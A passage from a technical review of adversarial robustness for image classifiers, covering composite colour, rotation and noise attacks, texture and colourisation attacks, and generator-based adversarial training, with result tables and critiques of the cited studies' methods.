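| Saturation | multiplies every saturation by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
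| Brightness | adds one number to every channel | −0.2 to 0.2 (51 levels of 255) |
| Contrast | multiplies every channel by one factor | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Rotation | turns the picture about its centre | −10° to 10° |
| L-infinity noise | adds a separate number to each pixel value | 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 4/255 on ImageNet |

The saturation edit multiplies each pixel's saturation, so it leaves grey pixels grey, unlike Hosseini and Poovendran's edit. The contrast edit pulls all values towards black instead of the picture's average, so a factor of 0.7 darkens the picture as well as reducing its contrast.

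The paper's hue formula probably contains a slip. It gives the new hue as $\mathrm{clip}_{[0,2\pi]}(x_H+\delta_H)$, which sets any value outside the range to the nearest endpoint. A shift of −π would then send every hue from red through yellow and green to cyan to 0, which is red, so a green frog on a yellow leaf would become a red frog on a red leaf. Rotating the hues around the colour wheel would keep the two colours different.

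*Composite-Adv*, the code that Hsiung and colleagues released, probably does rotate the hue wheel. It requires version 0.6.3 of the image library Kornia, whose hue function adds the shift and takes the remainder after division by 2π, so hues wrap around. For example, a hue of 0.5 shifted by −2 becomes −1.5, which is the same angle as 4.78. If the attack calls this function, as seems likely, its hue edit matches the one in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*. Re-implementing the attack from the formula alone would give a different and more destructive edit.

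Shifts of −π and π produce the same colours, but the update rule treats them as separate limits. If the search reaches π and a larger shift would improve the attack, it stays at π instead of continuing from −π.

### Optimising one edit at a time

Let $A_1,\dots,A_n$ be the edits and $\pi$ an order, so that $\pi(1)$ is the edit that comes first. The composite picture is

$$x_{\text{c-adv}} = A_{\pi(n)}\big(A_{\pi(n-1)}(\cdots A_{\pi(1)}(x))\big).$$

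The attack tunes the edits singly, in order. For edit $k$ it starts from a random setting in the allowed interval $[\alpha_k,\beta_k]$ and repeats

$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[\alpha_k,\beta_k]}\Big(\delta_k^{t} + \eta_k\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta_k} L\big(\mathcal{F}(A_k(x;\delta_k^{t})),\,y\big)\Big),\qquad \eta_k = 2.5\cdot\frac{\beta_k-\alpha_k}{2T}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the classifier, $L$ is its loss, $y$ is the true label, $x$ is the image after the previous edits, and $T$ is the number of steps, which is seven in training and ten in testing. After $T$ steps, the attack fixes the setting and moves on to the next edit.

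The step size lets a search travel 1.25 times the width of the interval, so it can reach either end from any starting point. However, the steps are coarse for an edit controlled by one number. With seven steps, each one changes the hue by 64 degrees, and the steps never shrink because the rule uses only the sign of the gradient. A search can step over a narrow band of harmful hues. At test time, the attack therefore checks the label at every step and returns the picture at the first error. Turning this check off lowered the success rate by about two percentage points, according to the *Supplementary Material*, presumably because some searches found an error and then stepped past it.

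Tuning the edits in turn is greedy, since the hue is chosen without regard to the rotation that will follow. Hsiung and colleagues also tried optimising all the settings jointly for a given order, but this attack was weaker. Against a ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity noise, all six edits in a learned order succeeded on 95.8% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images when tuned in turn and on 72.0% when tuned jointly. The best joint settings must be at least as harmful as the best greedy ones, because the joint search could choose the same values. The joint search therefore failed to find the best settings, possibly because it had more variables to handle.

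They also compared the attack with a grid search, using the five semantic edits in one fixed order. With ten points per edit, the grid has 100,000 versions of each image, while the gradient search takes 250 steps (ten for each of the five edits, with five restarts). The gradient search fooled more images in much less time. Engstrom and colleagues had found the reverse for rotations and shifts, but their grid covered only three settings. A grid over five settings has to be much coarser to keep the computation manageable.

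### One picture, step by step

For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a red truck, with a typical pixel of (200, 50, 50), could be altered in the order hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation, noise. The settings below are invented, but all lie within the limits.

1. The attack draws a random hue shift, measures how the loss changes with it and moves it ten times. It ends at 120 degrees, and the pixel becomes (50, 200, 50). The network still outputs "truck".
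2. Working on the green truck, the attack raises saturation by the maximum factor of 1.3. The pixel becomes (5, 200, 5).
3. Brightness falls by 0.2, or 51 levels. Red and blue would go below zero, so they stop there, giving (0, 149, 0).
4. Contrast drops to 0.7, giving (0, 104, 0).
5. The attack turns the picture by 10 degrees. A pixel 12 places from the centre moves by about two places.
6. Ten steps of PGD add noise of up to 8 levels, computed for the dark green, tilted truck.

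If the network gives a wrong label at any point, the attack stops and returns that picture. Otherwise it changes the order and tries again from the original, for up to five rounds.

The order of the edits changes the result. With contrast before brightness, the pixel at the end of step 4 would have been (0, 89, 0). Several mild edits can also add up to a large one. The red channel has moved by 200 levels, and in a dim photograph step 3 would have set every channel value below 51 to 0. A person would probably still recognise the truck in daylight, but the training loop doesn't check whether the label is still correct after all six edits at their extremes.

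Real searches often, but not always, end at the edge of an interval. An independent code repository named after Hosseini and Poovendran's paper re-implements the five single semantic edits and lists the settings found for some CIFAR-10 pictures. One ship was classified as a "frog" after a hue shift of only 11 degrees, and a car as a "dog" after a shift of 105 degrees. A truck was classified as a "ship" at the lowest allowed saturation, 0.7.

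### Learning the order

Six edits can be applied in 720 orders, too many to try on every image. Hsiung and colleagues instead use gradients to adjust the order. They write an order as a permutation matrix, with one row per position and one column per edit, where each row and column has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They then relax this to a matrix $Z$ that can contain fractions, as long as every row and every column adds up to 1.

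To learn how good an order is, the attack builds a blended picture. At each position it applies all the edits to the current picture separately and takes their average, weighted by the entries of that row:

$$x_{\text{surr}}^{i} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{ij}\,A_j\big(x_{\text{surr}}^{i-1};\delta_j\big),\qquad x_{\text{surr}}^{0}=x.$$

This picture looks like a double exposure and serves only for calculation. Because it depends smoothly on every $z_{ij}$, the attack can compute how the loss would change if, say, rotation had more weight in second place. It then updates the whole table:

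$$Z^{t} = \mathcal{S}\Big(\exp\big(Z^{t-1} + \partial L/\partial Z^{t-1}\big)\Big).$$

The exponential makes all entries positive, but the rows and columns no longer sum to 1. Sinkhorn normalisation, $\mathcal{S}$, corrects this by dividing each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeating, here 20 times. For example, it turns the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1) into one with rows close to (0.63, 0.37) and (0.37, 0.63).

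The last step turns fractions back into a strict order. Suppose the table for three edits is:

| | Hue | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The paper's formula for this step takes the largest entry in each row, which here would put hue both first and second. But the text names the Hungarian algorithm, which uses every edit once and finds the assignment with the highest total. Here the best total is 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.55 = 1.40, so the order is hue, rotation, noise.

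Applying the edits in a learned order fooled networks more often than applying them in a random order, by an average of 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on ImageNet. Hsiung and colleagues ran the full attack ten times on CIFAR-10 and found the difference significant for every network (p < 0.001). The cause is easier to see in tests with only two edits. The table gives the share of correctly classified ImageNet pictures that each attack caused the network to misclassify.

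| Success rate (%), ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Noise alone | Hue, then noise | Noise, then hue | Contrast, then noise | Noise, then contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L-infinity noise | 46.3 | 72.3 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 48.8 |
| Combined training | 57.9 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 64.2 | 57.6 |

Noise does more harm when it comes last. That is what one would expect, since noise computed last fits the picture the network receives, while later edits distort noise computed first. The contrast columns suggest a second mechanism. A factor of 0.7 shrinks every difference between pixels by 30%, but the noise limit stays the same, so noise after the contrast edit is as strong relative to the picture as a limit 43% higher would be without it. When noise comes first, the contrast edit shrinks the noise along with the picture and adds almost nothing to the damage. (The noise-alone attack used 20 steps, twice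 as many as the noise in a composite attack, so small differences from that column mean little.)

### Choices in the training recipe

Combined training uses the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues, with the composite attack as the inner search. Every training picture receives all six edits, with seven search steps for each edit and no early stopping. Each weight update therefore requires 42 gradient computations for the attack, compared with seven when training on pixel perturbations alone. All pictures in a batch receive the edits in the same order.

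Hsiung and colleagues fine-tune a network already trained against L-infinity noise. They found training from scratch unstable, and the fine-tuned networks reached higher clean accuracy than most of those trained from scratch. The evidence for this choice is mainly a plot of clean accuracy over 150 epochs.

The loss function made a larger difference. The alternative they tried is TRADES, from a 2019 paper, which trains on the clean picture's label and adds a penalty when the network's output for the altered picture differs from its output for the clean one:

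$$L\big(\mathcal{F}(x),y\big) + \beta\cdot\max_{x'} L\big(\mathcal{F}(x),\mathcal{F}(x')\big).$$

On CIFAR-10 with random orders in training, the ResNet-50 kept 66.0% accuracy under the five semantic edits with Mądry and colleagues' loss and 40.4% with TRADES. Under all six edits it kept 18.8% and 3.7%, respectively. The 3.7% is no higher than the noise-trained ResNet-50 scored without fine-tuning. WideResNet-34 showed the same pattern, with 67.8% against 34.0% under the semantic edits. Hsiung and colleagues don't explain the gap. The setting of $\beta$ may matter, because a small value would let the network concentrate on clean pictures.

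Training with learned rather than random orders of edits brings little benefit against the five semantic edits. A ResNet-50 scored 66.6% with learned orders and 66.0% with random ones, while a WideResNet-34 did slightly better with random orders, scoring 67.8% compared with 66.7%. Learned orders helped more when pixel noise was added as a sixth edit, where the ResNet-50 scored 21.8%, compared with 18.8% for random orders.

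That gain takes a lot of computing. On eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, training the ResNet-50 took about 16 hours with random orders and 28 with learned ones. The WideResNet-34 took 28 and 55 hours, respectively. On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders, and training still took about three days on 64 GPUs, or some 4,600 GPU-hours.

They also tested whether the search is needed. They applied random edits in random orders to a copy of the CIFAR-10 training set in advance, then ran regular adversarial training on it with WideResNet-34. Accuracy under the five semantic edits in a learned order was 12.6% when training started from scratch, 28.5% when it started from a standard network and 47.5% when it started from a network trained with TRADES against noise. Combined training with learned orders reached 66.7%.

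Hsiung and colleagues conclude from the 19-point difference that the searches over settings and orders are both essential, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Random orders did just as well against these edits, so order can't be the reason. The pre-generated pictures also stayed the same from epoch to epoch, whereas the search produces new ones at every step. Hsiung and colleagues also cite the TRADES paper for the baseline's adversarial training. If they used that loss, the baseline was at a disadvantage, because combined training with TRADES scored 34.0% on this test, below the 47.5% from pre-generated edits. Optimised edits probably help, given what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations, but how much of the 19 points they account for is unknown. A fairer test would draw new random edits at each step and keep the same loss.

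### Accuracy under composite attacks

All the CIFAR-10 networks in this table are ResNet-50s. A "learned" order is one that the attack optimised at test time.

| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 | Standard training | L-infinity training | Combined training, random orders | Combined training, learned orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five semantic edits, random order | 59.7 | 31.5 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| Five semantic edits, learned order | 44.2 | 21.3 | 66.0 | 66.6 |
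| All six edits, random order | 0.0 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| All six edits, learned order | 0.0 | 3.7 | 18.8 | 21.8 |

Training only on pixel noise cut accuracy under the semantic edits from 44.2% to 21.3%, and from 20.6% to 9.0% on ImageNet. Such training may therefore leave a classifier more vulnerable to changes in colour and lighting. Combined training more than reverses the loss on both datasets, but with all six edits, the best ResNet-50 still mislabels nearly four in five images.

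On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues lengthened the attack by one edit at a time, which shows how quickly the damage accumulates.

| Accuracy (%) on ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hue | + saturation | + rotation | + brightness | + contrast | + noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 50.9 | 45.8 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Combined training | 51.0 | 48.2 | 44.5 | 42.2 | 38.9 | 11.8 |

The standard and combined networks are equally accurate under the hue attack alone, partly because the standard network has higher clean accuracy (76.1%, against 60.0% for the combined network). The combined network loses far less accuracy than the standard one with each further edit, but adding noise then cuts its accuracy from 38.9% to 11.8%. A network trained on L-infinity noise alone ended at 2.8%.

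Which edits accompany the noise also matters. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 trained with learned orders scored 46.6% under 20 steps of noise alone, 43.5% with hue and saturation edits added, and 32.5% with brightness and contrast edits added instead. The larger drop fits the arithmetic above, since lower contrast makes a fixed amount of noise relatively stronger. Training can't restore the differences between pixels that the contrast edit has shrunk, although it can teach a network to ignore a colour shift.

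Composite attacks also appear to change how defended networks rank. Hsiung and colleagues took the ten best CIFAR-10 models for L-infinity noise on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and compared their rankings under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four noise attacks, and the composite attack. The rank correlation was 0.36 when the composite attack used a random order and 0.38 when it used a learned order. They took this as a sign that noise benchmarks do not fully measure robustness. However, the rankings under the two versions of the composite attack correlated even less with each other, at 0.16. Ten models of similar strength are too few to rank reliably, so the low correlations may be mostly due to chance.

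### Each edit alone, and the price in noise robustness

Tests with single edits show where combined training helped. These are again ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 | Standard training | L-infinity training | Combined training, random orders | Combined training, learned orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 81.8 | 70.8 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Saturation | 94.0 | 84.8 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
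| Rotation | 88.1 | 79.5 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| Brightness | 92.1 | 77.0 | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Contrast | 93.7 | 79.9 | 79.7 | 79.5 |
| L-infinity noise (AutoAttack) | 0.0 | 49.2 | 38.7 | 41.9 |

L-infinity training lowered accuracy under the hue attack by 11 points, and combined training restored it to 81.2%. That is close to the most the combined networks could score, since they classify only about 82% of clean pictures correctly. Of the pictures each network had classified correctly, the hue attack fooled the standard network on 14.4%, the L-infinity-trained network on 19.3% and the combined network with random orders on 1.6%. Against saturation, rotation or contrast edits alone, though, the L-infinity-trained network does slightly better than the combined ones.

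The hue search may be too weak to show how vulnerable the classifier is to hue shifts. Ten gradient steps fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 14.4% of pictures, while Hosseini and Poovendran fooled a VGG16 on more than 14% with a single random hue shift. The comparison is loose because the networks differ, but ten steps guided by a gradient should do much better than one random shift. The independent repository got nearly the same result with its own ResNet-50, 81.65% accuracy, which makes a coding error less likely. The search steps may instead be too coarse, and testing a fine grid of hues would show whether they are.

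Sequences of edits also fooled the networks on pictures that survived every single-edit attack. Against the noise-trained ResNet-50, the five semantic edits succeeded on 19.3%, 2.6%, 9.3%, 11.7% and 8.4% of correctly classified pictures, so at most 51.3% fell to at least one edit applied alone. In sequence, the edits succeeded on 75.5%, so at least 24% of the pictures fell only to the combination. For the combined network with learned orders, the single edits add up to at most 14.9% and the sequence reached 18.8%, an excess of at least 3.9%. Some of the excess may come from the sequence having more search steps and several rounds, but the gap for the noise-trained network is large, as Tramèr and Boneh's result for a linear model would suggest.

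The clearest cost of combined training is in the last row. Accuracy under AutoAttack noise fell from 49.2% to 41.9% with learned orders and to 38.7% with random ones. The loss recurs elsewhere:

- On WideResNet-34, a TRADES network trained only on noise scored 52.5%, and the two combined networks 42.2% and 40.0%.
- On ImageNet, noise robustness fell from 28.9% to 20.9%.
- On SVHN, it fell from 44.2% to 38.2% with learned orders and 36.9% with random ones.

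Colour training also had less room to improve accuracy on SVHN, because a standard network already scored 93.3% under the hue attack, compared with 95.4% on clean pictures.

Hsiung and colleagues describe a trade-off between noise robustness and semantic robustness, but their training recipe could be responsible for part of the loss. Every training picture has all six edits, so the network never trains on noise added to an unaltered picture, which is the case AutoAttack tests. When the order is random, noise comes last only one time in six, and otherwise later edits distort it. Learned orders would tend to put noise late if that does the most harm, as the two-edit tests suggest, and the networks trained on them did keep more noise robustness. Mixing some noise-only pictures into each batch would show how much of the loss is avoidable. Until someone runs that test, a developer whose main worry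 is pixel noise should expect to lose 6 to 12 points by adding the other edits in this way.

### Stronger composite attacks

The scores above come from one attack, and a stronger one lowers them. In *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) allow the same edit to appear more than once. They divide an edit's range among its repeats to keep the total within the original limits, so two rotations may each turn the picture by at most 5 degrees. An evolutionary search looks for sequences of up to eight edits that fool the most pictures while changing them little in L2 distance. For CIFAR-10, the search used a VGG19 and found the sequence rotation, saturation, hue, saturation, contrast, rotation, brightness. Sun, Yao and colleagues reused this sequence on other networks without searching again.

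On CIFAR-10, the original method with a learned order reduced a standard ResNet-18's accuracy to 27.6%, and the longer sequence reduced it to 15.7%. Sun and colleagues retrained five networks with combined training. The longer sequences raised the attack success rate against these networks by 5 to 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10, though accuracy stayed above 50%. Against an ImageNet model with combined training, the increase was 15 to 20 points. Combined training was still the best of the five defences they compared on ImageNet.

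Sun and colleagues measured these gains against a weakened version of the original attack. They gave each of its edits two search steps, instead of the ten Hsiung and colleagues use, and gave each of their own repeated edits one step. This makes the computation roughly equal, but it doesn't show that the longer sequences beat the original attack at full strength. The ImageNet tests used only 500 pictures.

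They attribute the gain to each repetition starting from a new random setting, which helps the search escape poor local peaks. When they tested this with rotation alone, one, two and three repetitions succeeded on 8.3%, 8.7% and 9.7% of pictures, an effect too small to explain gains of 15 points. They concede that repeating the hue edit also loosens the limits, and that dividing the range doesn't fully prevent this, because the second shift acts on a picture that the first has already changed. Most of the advantage may come from finding a better sequence. On an ImageNet network trained against noise with a fast method, a random search over five-edit orders had a success rate of 25.8%, and a more careful search over the same orders reached 32.1%. Allowing repetitions raised it to 55.0%.

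This search did not include noise, so it does not show how far the 21.8% accuracy for all six edits would fall. That figure is probably also too high because Hsiung and colleagues used ordinary PGD, for speed, to generate the noise in composite attacks. On the same network, accuracy under noise alone was 46.6% with PGD and 41.9% with AutoAttack.

All of these tests stay close to the training set. The test attacks use the same six edits in the same ranges as the training attacks, with ten search steps instead of seven, and the longer sequences of Sun and colleagues recombine five of the six. *CARBEN* (2022), Hsiung and colleagues' public benchmark for composite attacks, covers combinations of the same kind. High scores here show that the network has learned these edits and many of their combinations, but they don't measure its robustness to a saturation change beyond a factor of 1.3, a recolouring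 that changes reds and blues differently, or a flow field that bends the outline of the truck.

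## Training on texture transfer, style changes and generator edits

The six composite edits are arithmetic on pixel values. To replace an object's surface pattern, or to change its lighting and material together, an attacker needs a second neural network that produces the new picture. Running that network at every step of the search makes training compute-intensive, and its output may no longer show the original class.

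### How tAdv and cAdv work

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, 2019) built tAdv, an attack that changes an image's texture, and cAdv, which changes its colour. They tested both on ImageNet photographs from ten classes, each time aiming for a specific wrong label.

tAdv adds the texture of a second picture, the texture source, to the picture under attack. It measures texture with VGG19, an older classifier whose weights stay fixed. Each layer of VGG19 outputs a stack of maps called channels, and each channel responds wherever the picture contains a certain pattern, such as orange patches or vertical stripes. A Gram matrix holds one number for each pair of channels, found by multiplying the two maps position by position and adding up the results.

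Suppose a picture has four positions, and the "orange" channel responds with strength 1 at the first and third. If the "stripes" channel responds equally at the same two positions, the matrix entry for the pair is 2. If it responds at the second and fourth instead, the entry is 0. Shuffling the positions changes neither result, so the matrix shows which patterns occur together but not where, which is a fair description of texture.

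Earlier style-transfer methods often compare channels within one layer. tAdv pairs a layer $m$ with the next, coarser layer $n$, whose maps it first enlarges to the same size (written $\mathcal{U}$):

$$G_{ij}^{m,n}(I)=\sum_{p} f_{i,p}^{m}(I)\;\mathcal{U}f_{j,p}^{n}(I)$$

The attack then changes the pixels of the victim picture $I_v$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,L_{t}(I_v, I_t)+\beta\,J(\mathcal{F}(I_v),t).$$

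The texture term $L_t$ adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of the victim and the texture source $I_t$, scaled by how much the victim's own entries vary. The second term is the classifier $\mathcal{F}$'s loss for the wrong class $t$, which falls as its prediction moves towards that class. tAdv omits the term that ordinary style transfer uses to preserve the object's shape. Instead, it starts from the original photograph and stops early, after 14 steps of L-BFGS (an optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients) or after three rounds of 14. The texture source is the picture of the wrong class nearest to the victim in feature space, because randomly chosen sources left visible artefacts.

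With texture weight $\alpha=250$ and classifier weight $\beta=0.001$, one round made a ResNet-50 output the chosen wrong class on 97.99% of pictures. Without the classifier term ($\beta=0$), success was 25.00% at $\alpha=250$ but 99.61% at $\alpha=500$. The results for $\beta=0$ and $\beta=0.0001$ agree to two decimals at every texture weight from 500 up, so either a term that small had no effect or a row was copied by mistake. If the 99.61% figure is right, the texture of a similar-looking picture from the wrong class is enough to fool an undefended network, and a developer could make harmful training pictures without using the classifier's gradients.

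cAdv discards a photograph's colour and uses a pretrained colourisation network $\mathcal{C}$ to put colour back. The network takes the brightness channel $X_L$, a few colour hints $X_{ab}$, and a mask $M$ that marks where the hints apply. The attack leaves the brightness alone and adjusts the hints and mask:

$$\min_{M,\,X_{ab}}\; J\big(\mathcal{F}(\mathcal{C}(X_L,X_{ab},M)),\,t\big)$$

The attack leaves brightness unchanged, so outlines stay visible. To keep the colours plausible, it sorts the photograph's colours into eight clusters and uses the colourisation network's output to estimate how uncertain each cluster's colour is. It then takes 50 true-colour hints from the four least uncertain clusters. A road therefore tends to stay grey, while an umbrella can change colour. An alternative version altered the colourisation network's weights instead of its hints, and produced colours typical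 of the wrong class. For example, it turned a grey road blue, and the classifier output "tench", a fish. The version with hints succeeded against ResNet-50 on 99.78% of pictures.

Both attacks make changes well beyond the usual limits for pixel noise. The largest change to any value in an image averaged about 50 levels out of 255 for tAdv and 114 for cAdv. Online workers who saw an altered picture beside its original for three seconds judged the altered one more realistic 43.3% of the time for tAdv and 47.3% for cAdv, where guessing would give 50%. As in the StAdv study, the workers weren't asked what the object was.

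Bhattad and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on the images they had made to fool the ResNet-50. Images from the strongest setting of their texture attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-152 22.28% of the time and the adversarially trained one 6.94% of the time. For cAdv, their colour attack, the figures were 14.13% and 12.5%. Adversarial training therefore seems to help against texture changes but hardly at all against colour changes, which fits the weakness of noise-trained networks under hue shifts. However, these images were made for a different network, and an attacker who attacked the defended network directly would do better.

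### The cost of running them in training

VGG19 needs about five times as much computation per picture as ResNet-50, so one tAdv step, which runs both networks forwards and backwards, takes about as much computation as six training passes through the ResNet. Fourteen steps take roughly 85 passes per picture and three rounds take about 260, compared with eight for Mądry and colleagues' noise recipe. That is feasible on CIFAR-10, where Laidlaw and Feizi used about 50 times the computation of ordinary training. On ImageNet, combined training with 42 attack gradients per update took about 4,600 GPU-hours, and tAdv would take about twice as long for the same number of epochs.

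cAdv has no fixed number of steps. It runs until the classifier outputs the chosen class and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 between iterations, so a batch of training pictures would take as long as its slowest member. Every step also runs the colourisation network. Bhattad and colleagues tested their pictures against existing defences and did not train on them.

Newer texture attacks take no less computation. *STAR*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, matches Gram matrices to those of a painting while an inner loop of 40 steps searches for a disturbance that would undo the attack, so that the final picture still fools other networks. Pictures made against a ResNet-50 fooled that network and five others on ImageNet 95% of the time on average. They tested only image-processing defences, such as JPEG compression and blurring. They limited the total change to 16 levels per colour value,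 only twice the usual limit for noise, so a test against a noise-trained classifier would have been informative.

### Random styles and altered feature statistics

The substitute that needs the least computation is to restyle the training set once, before training. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues did this in 2018 with Stylized-ImageNet, in which each ImageNet photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. They built it to study whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. A fast style-transfer network needs one forward pass per picture, and training then proceeds as usual.

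This is random augmentation, so it doesn't search for the worst style. A developer with more compute could use worst-of-k training, which draws several paintings for each photograph and trains on the version with the highest loss. Paintings are less likely than tAdv's texture sources to make the label doubtful. A cat with visible brushstrokes is still a cat, but tAdv by design takes its texture from the wrong class, and the label of a cat with fox fur may be arguable.

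The next substitute needs no style-transfer network, because it changes the style inside the classifier. At some early layer, the developer computes each channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions, then replaces them with new values:

$$h' = \sigma'\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\mu'$$

Here $h$ is the channel's response at one position. A channel with the values 1 and 3 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising the mean to 3 and halving the standard deviation gives 2.5 and 3.5. The larger value stays in the same position, so the layout stays the same while the pattern's overall strength and contrast change. Fast style transfer uses the same operation. In the adversarial version, gradient steps choose the new mean $\mu'$ and standard deviation $\sigma'$ within a limit to raise the loss. A layer with 256 channels has 512 such settings, compared with about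 150,000 pixel values in a typical ImageNet input. Each step only has to run the layers above the chosen one.

The drawback is that the search alters features without producing a picture, so nobody can look at the result and tell whether it still shows a cat, or whether any photograph would produce those features. High accuracy against this attack is evidence about the classifier's upper layers, so a developer would still have to test the finished network on pictures whose texture has changed.

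### Searching a generator's code

Generators provide actual pictures, at a higher price. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used StyleGAN, a network that turns a code into a photograph-like image. The code has a separate part for each layer of the generator. Parts that feed the coarse layers control pose and other large features of a face, and parts that feed the fine layers mainly control its colouring. Gowal and colleagues write the code as $(z_{\parallel}, z_{\perp})$, where $z_{\parallel}$ may bear on the class and $z_{\perp}$ should not. Their method, AdvMix, keeps the first part and searches over the second:

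$$\tilde{z}_{\perp}^{\star}=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\tilde z_{\perp}\in\mathcal{Z}_{\perp}} L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_{\parallel},\tilde z_{\perp})),\,y\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $y$ the true label. The full procedure has five steps.

1. **Encode.** The developer finds a code that reproduces each training photograph. The search begins at the average code and takes 2,000 gradient steps, comparing the generator's output with the photograph both pixel by pixel and in the features of a VGG16. An extra term requires the picture to keep similar features when random fine codes replace its own, since several codes can reproduce the same photograph and some of them fall apart when mixed.
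2. **Perturb.** The coarse part stays fixed. The search draws a random fine part and moves it for seven steps of 0.005 in the direction that raises the loss, never more than 0.03 from its random start. It repeats this from five starts and keeps the worst result.
3. **Decode.** The generator turns the mixed code into a picture, and the developer shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels.
4. **Check the label.** AdvMix has no separate check. It relies on the assumption that $P(y\mid z_\parallel, z_\perp)=P(y\mid z_\parallel)$, meaning that the fine part carries no information about the class once the coarse part is known.
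5. **Train.** The classifier's weights take a gradient step on the new picture with the original label.

Encoding happens once per photograph but takes 2,000 steps, so it is a large job for a big dataset. After that, each weight update can need up to 35 passes per picture through both the generator and the classifier. The paper and its published code split the latent code at different layers, which matters for anyone reproducing the method. For faces, the paper gives the fine part as the resolutions from 128 to 1,024 pixels, which are the last eight of StyleGAN's 18 layers. The published code keeps the first eight layers fixed and varies the other ten, which adds the 64-pixel resolution.

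Gowal and colleagues tested AdvMix on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for forty facial attributes. They trained small networks to recognise smiling and three other attributes, which they left unnamed as sensitive. In the table, "edited" means accuracy after a stronger version of the same search, with ten starts of 20 steps. Random mixing uses the generator in the same way but draws the fine part at random.

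| Accuracy (%) on CelebA | Smiling, clean | Smiling, edited | Attribute 4, clean | Attribute 4, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.2 | 18.6 | 78.1 | 0.2 |
| L-infinity noise, limit 4 | 91.1 | 60.9 | 76.6 | 9.7 |
| L-infinity noise, limit 8 | 89.3 | 56.2 | 74.4 | 5.7 |
| Random mixing | 90.4 | 23.5 | 76.4 | 0.4 |
| AdvMix | 92.3 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 48.0 |

AdvMix had higher clean accuracy than standard training on all four attributes and removed about a fifth of the errors for smiling. Random mixing helped on three attributes and hurt on the fourth, so most of the gain comes from the search rather than the extra generated faces. Surprisingly, noise training also raised the smile classifier's accuracy against generator edits from 18.6% to 60.9%, but it did little for attribute 4.

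The 0.2% for attribute 4 may be misleading. The edits can add make-up or change skin tone, which can change the true label for CelebA attributes such as pale skin, rosy cheeks and heavy make-up. If attribute 4 is one of these, some of the answers counted as errors are correct for the edited face. The attribute names are withheld, so nobody outside the group can check whether the independence assumption holds for attribute 4.

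### Generating the whole picture

Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, avoided the encoding step by not starting from photographs. They draw a random StyleGAN code, decode it, and then alter two groups of settings in the generator. Style variables control the larger features of the picture, and noise variables control fine random detail such as the exact fall of hair. Each step moves the settings so that the classifier's output shifts towards the class it considers least likely:

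$$\mathbf{y}^{(k+1)}=\mathbf{y}^{(k)}-\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{y}^{(k)}}J(F(g(\mathbf{y}^{(k)},\boldsymbol{\eta}^{(k)})),\,ll)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ denotes the style variables, $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ the noise variables, $g$ the generator, $F$ the classifier and $ll$ the least likely class. The same rule updates the noise variables, with their own step size. The search ends once the classifier makes an error.

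Half of the training images are clean. The search alters one group of neighbouring layers at a time (layers 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, and so on), so that the training set contains coarse, medium and fine changes. The training set includes only edited images that fool the classifier in fewer than ten steps, because longer searches tend to produce unrealistic pictures. This limit probably excludes a fair number of style edits, since fooling the classifier through style on LSUN, a large set of photographs of scenes and objects, took 6.8 or 9.1 steps on average, depending on the type of attack.

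Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case, from 88.9% to 89.5% on LSUN scenes, from 95.7% to 96.2% for gender in high-resolution CelebA faces, and from 96.1% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10. A classifier of cars and cats trained on LSUN also improved on ImageNet photographs, from 91.4% to 92.0%. Gains of about half a point could change with different random seeds. The baseline classifier was trained without generated pictures, so part of the gain may come from the extra data and not from the attack.

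The results against other attacks are more striking. Each row of the table shows a classifier trained on one attack family. The perceptual attack limits how much a picture's features inside a neural network may change, a distance meant to match human judgement of how different two pictures look.

| Accuracy (%) on LSUN, by training attack | Clean | Generator edits | Pixel noise (PGD) | StAdv | Recolouring | Perceptual |
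|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator edits | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| Pixel noise | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| Recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 88.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 60.7 | 1.7 |
| StAdv | 76.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 66.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Perceptual | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

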